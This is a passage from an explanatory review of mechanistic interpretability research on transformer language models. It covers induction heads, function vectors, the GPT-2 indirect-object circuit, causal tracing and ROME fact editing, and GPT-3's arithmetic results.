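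Elhage and colleagues discovered this mechanism in two-layer toy transformers. It works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a stored table of common word pairs could not predict. When the sequence repeats, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's score.

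Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's average loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, and tracked this difference during the training of 34 models. In models with more than one layer, it jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about $e^{0.4}$, or 1.5, times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed at the same time as the jump. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

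The timing could have a common cause. Perhaps this is when a model learns to combine heads from different layers at all, which would help with many things besides induction. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key $k_j$ from each earlier position $j$. They let each head mix in the key from one position before:

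$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. With this change, a head can find B by matching the token before it, without help from another layer. One-layer models now made the jump, which they had never done before, and deeper models made it earlier.

Removing induction heads from trained models gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning disappeared. In small models with MLP blocks it also fell, but there the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret, because MLP blocks may depend on the head's output. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

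| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives examples from large models of induction heads that do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passes the random-token test also attends to the matching word when the model translates between English, French and German. Another handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the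 same type. Such heads might be matching words by meaning instead of by exact token, but a few examples can't establish how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

Later experiments removed induction heads from somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

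### Function vectors

Copying can't explain every few-shot task. If a prompt gives "hot: cold" and "big: small" and then ends with "fast:", the answer "slow" appears nowhere in it. In October 2023, two groups reported that models condense such examples into a single vector that represents the task.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry this information. For each head $a$, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts for the same task $t$, which gives $\bar a^{\,t}$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small", which makes the task hard to infer. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replaced one head's output with its average from the proper prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

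$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

In GPT-J, they selected the 10 heads out of 448 with the largest average effect across tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the *function vector* for the task, $v_t = \sum_a \bar a^{\,t}$. To test it, they added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. These are the average accuracies (in percent) on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French:

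| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

Todd and colleagues tested only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so the scores measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed 'The word x can be understood as a synonym for', it wrote an antonym 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% of the time with it.

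Adding the vector $v$ has much less effect in late layers, which suggests that it produces antonyms by triggering a computation in the layers that follow. It can't simply shift each word's vector to its antonym's, because if adding $v$ to "hot" gave "cold" and adding it to "cold" gave "hot", then $2v$ would have to be zero.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the whole residual stream vector from a middle layer instead of combining heads. One of their prompts pairs apple with red and lime with green, then ends with corn. To keep information about corn out of the vector, they recorded it with plum as the last item instead. They then inserted the vector into a run whose prompt contained only corn. Across 18 tasks and several models, this preserved about 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy, while the same prompts without the vector reached only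 10–20%.

They also made the vector conflict with the examples. In one test, the examples in the prompt changed verbs from the present to the past tense, but the inserted vector came from a task that adds "-ing". The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In a similar test, the examples picked the last item of a list, the vector came from a task that picks the first, and the model gave the first item 78% of the time. Changing the vector changes which task the model performs, as the content test for representation requires. Viewed through the logit lens, some of these vectors resemble descriptions of their tasks. For the task of naming capitals, the top tokens included "capital" and "cities", neither of which was in the prompt.

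This helps answer whether examples teach GPT-3 a new task or help it recognise an old one, a question Brown and colleagues left open. One vector can't plausibly hold the opposite of every word, so the antonyms must be in the weights, and the examples mostly determine that the model should use them. This suggests that the model recognises the task, at least when the task is familiar. The lines with "June grape: 1" are different, since the model can learn which number belongs to which type only from the prompt. Hendel and colleagues point out that they studied simple tasks with one-token answers and did not explain how the model builds or uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still calls the mechanism poorly understood and conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples.

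### Which heads matter more in larger models

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt ranked every head by its induction score and by its function-vector score. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% of both rankings. However, function-vector heads usually scored higher on induction than about 90% of all heads. Removing a model's strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some of its function-vector heads.

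Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by removing induction heads that were not in the top 2% for function vectors, and, separately, function-vector heads that were not in the top 2% for induction. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

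This does not refute the results of Olsson and colleagues, because they measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models, although their lead shrank as model size increased. Copying helps to predict a long article, which repeats many names and phrases, but it doesn't supply an antonym. Researchers had called both abilities "in-context learning".

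Induction may be a stepping stone to the more abstract function-vector mechanism. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as strong induction heads, although some never went through that stage, and no head changed in the other direction.

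*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) confirms that function-vector heads matter for tasks whose answers a model can't copy. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same division between function-vector heads and induction heads in three more models. It also finds that models that gained layers during training, or that run some layers repeatedly, depended more on induction heads than an ordinary transformer did. GPT-3 is an ordinary transformer in this respect, so function vectors are the better guess for how it produces few-shot answers. It is also 25 times the size of the largest model in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison.

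### Tracing a name through GPT-2

Function vectors and induction heads each explain one step of a prediction. Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain a whole prediction in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as this model. The model scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences. The average gap was 3.56 points, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

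Their main tool was *activation patching*, the method that Marks and Tegmark used when they copied vectors from a run about Toronto into a run about Chicago. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt. In the corrupted run, it processes a version without the information that matters, such as the same sentence with three different names, so that none repeats. In the patched run, researchers repeat one of these runs but replace one component's activation with its value from the other. Copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. If $F$ is the score difference between the names, the first kind of patch gives head $h$ the effect

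$$F(\text{clean}) - F(\text{clean},\; h := h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Suppose the difference falls from 3.5 to 2.0 (an invented result). The head's effect is then 1.5, but some of this may come from later heads that use its output. Wang and colleagues therefore developed *path patching*, which changes only what a head sends directly to a chosen destination and holds the other heads at their original values. They worked backward from the model's output, first finding the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

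The effect of removing a component depends heavily on the value that replaces its output. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set 12 neurons in a small Qwen model to zero, and the model's preference for the right capital city fell by 27%. Giving the same neurons their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so they could not have carried information about a particular city. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the output of each head they removed with its average over sentences of the same form with three different names. This keeps the grammar but removes the repetition of a name.

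They ended up with a circuit of 26 attention heads:

| Heads | Number | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and signal a repetition |
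| S-inhibition | 4 | The final "to" | Pass on the signal, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final "to" | Lower the scores of names they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The final "to" | Mostly copy names, if the name movers are missing |

The induction heads would usually help to predict "went", the word that followed "John" earlier. In this circuit, other heads unexpectedly use their output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. The purpose of the negative name movers is unclear, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training loss when those predictions are wrong.

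The best evidence concerns the S-inhibition heads. They transmit both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences, chosen so that either signal could point to the wrong name. The resulting score difference was approximately

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ and $t$ are 1 if the position and name signals are the original ones and −1 if they are reversed. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the measured difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, and GPT-2 preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The information about which name to avoid thus passes the content test.

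### Faithfulness, completeness and the backup heads

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit accounts for the model's behaviour by removing every attention head outside it. The score difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the original. How closely the circuit matches the full model is called its *faithfulness*. The MLP blocks stayed in place, so the 26 heads did not produce this result alone.

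Faithfulness isn't enough. Imagine that a model has two separate circuits for the same task, and either one suffices. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and miss half of the mechanism. The *completeness* test would reveal this, because it removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$ and compares the results:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

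The gap should be small for every possible $K$. If $K$ is the one circuit that the researcher found, removing it leaves nothing of $C$, but $M$ still does the task. For GPT-2, the gap was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the set that produced the largest gap, they found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the full model's score difference. The sets that produced such large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

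Wang and colleagues had found the backup heads by removing all three name movers at once. The score difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads that normally contribute little made up most of the loss. They suspect that GPT-2 learned to compensate for missing heads because its training randomly switched off parts of the network. A researcher who relied on this removal alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Including the backups in the circuit also doesn't improve its faithfulness score. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the complete circuit, but it did worse when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

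### How much of the sentence the circuit explains

The 26 heads follow a simple rule: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. A person who reads the sentence works out that John is giving the drink away, so he can't be receiving it. The rule doesn't involve giving, drinks or stores. It gives the same answer as the person on all the test sentences because Wang and colleagues generated them from 15 templates that each contain two names and repeat one of them.

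If this explanation is right, repeating the correct name should cause mistakes. Suppose a passage says that John and Mary went shopping, adds that Mary had a good day, and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". A reader would still say "Mary". GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of such passages, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. So GPT-2 relies on repetition in a way that a reader following the story would not. But it still favored the correct name in more than three quarters of the harder passages, and the circuit doesn't account for this.

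The circuit also doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicts a name. The averages that replaced the other heads preserve whatever all the sentences have in common, including that a person comes next. The MLP blocks might contribute to this prediction. Removing any single one after the first did little damage, but removing them all left the model unable to do the task, and Wang and colleagues left their role for later work. By the standards of Beckmann and Queloz, the circuit is some evidence of a general procedure, since it works for any pair of names. The procedure keeps track of the text, and nothing in the circuit represents who has the drink.

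Evidence from other sentences and models is mixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work that found consistent circuits for this task across models of different sizes and other work in which GPT-2's circuit failed on some harmless variations of the input. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such sentences but only 0.63 on sentences with three.

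### More than one circuit for the same task

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Researchers have since automated the search, but the programs often find different circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) penalised their search for reusing connections it had already found. In GPT-2, they found two sets of about 1,200 connections each, out of about 32,500. The model picked the right name every time using either set alone, with all other connections set to zero, even though the two sets shared only 96 connections. Twenty such searches produced sets that shared just 11.

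They also found a chain of three connections that is right 86.7% of the time by itself. It runs from the input through the first MLP block and head 7 in layer 10 to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which suggests why the chain works. With everything else set to zero, nothing makes the head attend to one position more than another. It should therefore lower the score of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once, so "Mary" wins. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the score of that name, which is the right answer. If this explanation is correct, a set of connections can do a task in isolation by a method that the whole model doesn't use. Removing any one of the three connections from the intact model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The explanation doesn't predict this,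 so it must be incomplete.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is only one of many valid accounts of how a model does a task. Yavuz found something similar on a smaller scale. In three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, groups of 12 neurons could change the answer to a two-step question. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, either of two separate subsets of the 12 was enough to change the answer.

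Circuits with different parts may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task much like the one that defines induction heads, using either common or rare tokens. Circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches returned different circuits even with the same kind of token. The researchers also trained small transformers to use two different rules and confirmed that their tests could detect the difference.

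This makes the list of 26 GPT-2 heads less certain than the account of what they do, since another search might well return a different list. But the experiment with the reversed signals changed the intact model rather than an isolated piece of it, so it is still good evidence that GPT-2 uses information about the repeated name to choose the other one.

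## Where a model stores and retrieves facts

When GPT-2 ends a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", it copies the name from the prompt. It can't copy "Seattle" to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", because the word isn't in the prompt. Training must have stored the connection between the tower and the city somewhere in the weights. GPT-3 answered most TriviaQA questions without searching any documents, so its weights must hold many such connections. Researchers have corrupted and restored activations, and edited the weights, to find out where models store facts and how prompts retrieve them.

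### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers store all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". This hides which landmark the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
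3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but set one vector, at one token and one layer, back to its clean value. The rest of the network computes as usual.

The effect of a vector $h$ is the amount of probability that it brings back:

$$\text{effect}(h) = P_{\text{restored } h}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector recovered as much as 8.7 of those points, with the largest recovery in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. Restoring only the MLP blocks' contribution at the subject's last token recovered up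 to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

A vector can have a large effect without containing the answer, because later layers can look up the city from a vector that only identifies the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the restoration while holding the MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted values. Vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, so they had depended on later MLP blocks to supply the fact. Vectors in higher layers kept most of their effect, presumably because the MLP blocks below had already supplied it. Holding attention fixed did not produce this pattern. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of these middle layers could hold any fact equally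 well.

### Editing a lookup table

If this is right, changing one MLP block should change one fact. Meng and colleagues treat the block as a lookup table. The list of its neurons' activations at the subject's last token is the key $k$, and the matrix $W$, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors, returns the value $Wk$. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes $W$ in one layer so that the key for the Space Needle, $k_*$, returns a new value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris":

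$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The key is an activation averaged over texts that end with the subject's name. The search for $v_*$ adjusts the block's output at the last token of the name until the model predicts "Paris". It also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The matrix $C$ records which activation patterns are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, and $C^{-1}$ makes the edit respond less to those patterns.

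Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers, and that $C$ is the identity matrix and drops out. The first number of a value stands for Seattle and the second for Paris. The Space Needle has the (invented) key (1, 0) and returns (3, 0), while the Eiffel Tower has the key (0, 1) and returns (0, 3). To make the Space Needle return (0, 3) as well, the formula multiplies the required change by the key:

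$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-3\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The Eiffel Tower still returns (0, 3). But an edit can also change what is returned for subjects whose keys are similar to the edited one. Another Seattle building, with the key (0.8, 0.6), used to return (2.4, 1.8), which favours Seattle. It now returns (0, 4.2), which no longer does.

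ROME replaces one entry in the table by changing the whole matrix rather than a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the change as a column times a row, as in the example, so each row of the matrix changes by a multiple of that one row. Such a change is called "rank-one", and it leaves a regularity in the weights that can reveal which layer someone has edited.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one, both on the statement itself and on rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, the true answer should stay ahead. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

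| Method | Edited statement (%) | Rephrased prompts (%) | Similar subjects still right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a second network computes the edit) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The other editing methods either changed the model's answers about many similar subjects or failed on many rephrased prompts, and MEND did both. ROME largely avoided both problems, although rewording weakened its edits. On average, the false answer was 97.9 percentage points more probable than the true one on the edited statement and 62.7 points more probable on rephrased prompts.

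The edits also affected longer texts that the model wrote. After Meng and colleagues changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edited sentence mentioned neither Lister nor vaccines, so the model did more than repeat it. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

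### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

On average, ROME works best at the token and in the range of layers that causal tracing picks out. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that facts are stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing also works best at the traced layers for individual facts. The study traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine different layers. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, and editing that layer worked even for the many facts that tracing located in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20.

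If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work better where tracing finds more of that fact. But the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that nearly every edit succeeded, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial task that closely resembles it, where the edited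 model must give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name.

A successful ROME edit at one layer doesn't show that the original fact was stored there. The search for $v_*$ only requires that later layers respond to the new vector by predicting "Paris", whether or not the edited block contributed anything to "Seattle" before. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together add 5 points to the score of "Seattle" and that layer 6 adds nothing. An edit that makes layer 6 add 12 points to "Paris" will succeed, and the original fact will still be in layers 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model gathers in others. In their view, causal tracing shows where activations carry a fact, which is a different question from where researchers can best change it.

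ROME is still good evidence that a vector at the subject's last token can determine what a model writes about that subject across many wordings, but it is poor evidence about which weights held the original fact.

### From "Michael Jordan" to "basketball"

Another approach is to follow the information through the network as the model answers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that it completed correctly. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who found the linear board representation in Othello-GPT, explains this kind of recall with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Applied to this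 prompt, the account of Geva and colleagues has three steps:

1. At "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the information that the previous one was "Michael". MLP blocks then enrich the vector with facts about this person, such as "basketball" and "Chicago".
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "plays the sport of", to the last token.
3. Attention heads at the last token use this information to extract "basketball" from the vector at "Jordan".

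Since attention only reaches back, the model looks up many facts about Jordan before the prompt has indicated which one it will need.

Geva and colleagues studied the enrichment by applying the logit lens to the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Across all subjects, they measured what share of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to nearly half in the later layers. Switching off the early MLP blocks reduced it by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. The measure is rough, because a related word doesn't always reflect a fact about the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok".

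To study the other steps, they stopped the last token from attending to certain positions in a few neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, but in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before the subject's attributes. For 68.2% of GPT-2's answers, the combined output of the attention heads in at least one layer had the right answer as its top token. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads do more than copy that vector's top-ranked word.

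Some attention heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights directly linked one of the subject's tokens to that answer. Facts therefore can't be stored only in MLP blocks. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) shows a single MLP block at "Jordan" both combining the two names and recalling the facts, but calls this an idealized case.

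In newer models, recall usually takes several layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They processed Merkel's name in only some layers and used activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates in the others. If the model still output "German", the excluded layers weren't needed to recall the fact. Across 2,000 facts per model, the smallest sets they found contained about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, mostly early ones. A third of Llama's sets and more than three quarters of Qwen's skipped at least one layer between their first and last.

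For about 80% of the facts, Hochman and colleagues found a second set of layers that was enough to produce the right answer. These sets were longer and ended much deeper in the network. They resemble the backup heads in GPT-2's circuit for names, but it is unclear whether the models ever use them in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues call the popular picture of facts stored in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They also suggest an explanation for the results of Hase and colleagues. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored.

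### Edits that do not carry over

If a model kept one record of the Space Needle's location and used it for every purpose, moving the tower to Paris would also move it to France. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested edits for such consequences. In one of their examples, the musician Prince gets a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The table shows average accuracy for GPT-2 XL on four kinds of question, each with an example:

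| Kind of question | Example | ROME (%) | MEND (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5 | 39.1 |
| Further fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9 | 17.0 |
| Indirect description of the subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7 | 13.6 |
| Fact that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6 | 34.4 |

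The last row shows that the edits often damaged facts they should have left alone. CounterFact's test of similar subjects couldn't detect this because it doesn't cover other facts about the edited subject. The way ROME works may explain the damage. Its key identifies the subject but not the relation, so the new value enters the residual stream whenever Prince's name comes up, whatever the question.

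Edits carried over to other names for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. The key therefore seems to depend on who the person is and not just on the spelling of the name.

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. GPT-3, which they could test only in this way, had the best average score. These models can evidently work out many consequences of a new fact when it is in the prompt, so the failures after ROME edits can't all be due to an inability to reason.

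Some questions about an edited fact have no clear answer. If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, for example, it is unclear whether the tower was moved there or built there. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) argues that the edited statements alone can't determine how a model should answer more complex questions. It also describes generalization as "far from satisfactory" after years of work on editing.

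Editing facts in models that write out their reasoning brings new problems. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained a model on false facts such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish". In some cases, the model gave the new answer when it replied directly, but when it reasoned first, it recalled the new fact, called it "fictional" and went back to the old one. The old association had survived the training, much as "Seattle" can survive an edit to another layer. *CRANE* (2026) reports that in reasoning models that also process images, the methods that change weights enough for an edit to generalize also destroy the format of the written reasoning.

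Ordinary fine-tuning can leave a similar gap between recalling a fact and using it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught biomedical and academic facts to six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models recalled 97–100% of the facts but answered only 5–18% of the questions that required chaining two of them. Dai and colleagues then copied the vector for the named gene, drug or other item from one layer to another within the same model. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on these questions rose to 2.2–6.2 times its original value. They needed the right answers to find the best layers, so this is an upper limit and not a practical fix. But copying added no outside information, so the models must already have had the information they needed in layers where the rest of the computation couldn't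 use it.

### When a model gives the answer in only one phrasing

Suppose a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" correctly but gets "Michael Jordan earned his living by playing" wrong. Both prompts begin with the same name, so the vectors at "Jordan" are identical in every layer. If the model takes "basketball" from that vector for the first prompt, the same information is available for the second. The error must therefore arise after the name. For example, the vector at the last token may not indicate clearly enough that the answer should be a sport, or some other association may outweigh the answer.

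Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, found evidence that a model can represent the request for a fact separately from the fact. They asked Qwen2.5-3B which continent various countries are in, and compared its activations for pairs such as Kenya and China. From each difference they removed the part that distinguished the continents, and treated the remaining direction as the request. They found these directions with one wording of the question and tested them on two others. Reversing the direction changed both the answer and the information about the continent that formed in later layers. The request therefore had a similar form in all three wordings. The effect varied between models, and in a Llama model they found no sustained range of layers that showed it.

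Other phrasings change the lookup itself. In "The sport that Michael Jordan plays is", the relation comes before the name, so the relation can already influence the vector at "Jordan". A question that gives the attribute and asks for the subject needs a different key. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits. A model can fail on the second even if it stores the first correctly.

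A model that gives a fact in response to only one phrasing therefore represents something narrower than the fact as a person would state it. It has an association from a subject to an attribute, but only some of its computations can use that association. In the Jordan example, a probe could read "basketball" equally well in both prompts, but changing the represented sport to "tennis" might affect the answer to only one. Such a model lacks what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, which requires answers to differently worded questions to change together.

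## How a model adds two numbers

GPT-3 could store the Space Needle's city as a single association, but there are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, and one rule gives the sum of every pair. Addition therefore gives researchers a good chance of distinguishing a learned rule from memorised cases.

### GPT-3's sums

Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 2,000 random questions of each kind, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers. The table shows the percentage it got right, with no examples in the prompt and with 50:

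| Digits | Addition, no examples | Addition, 50 examples | Subtraction, no examples | Subtraction, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9 | 100.0 | 58.0 | 98.9 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 80.4 | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 9.9 |

With examples, GPT-3 also got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, and 21.3% of problems with three one-digit numbers, such as 6+(4×8). The smaller 13-billion-parameter model did much worse at addition, getting 55.5% of the two-digit problems right and 8.4% of the three-digit ones.

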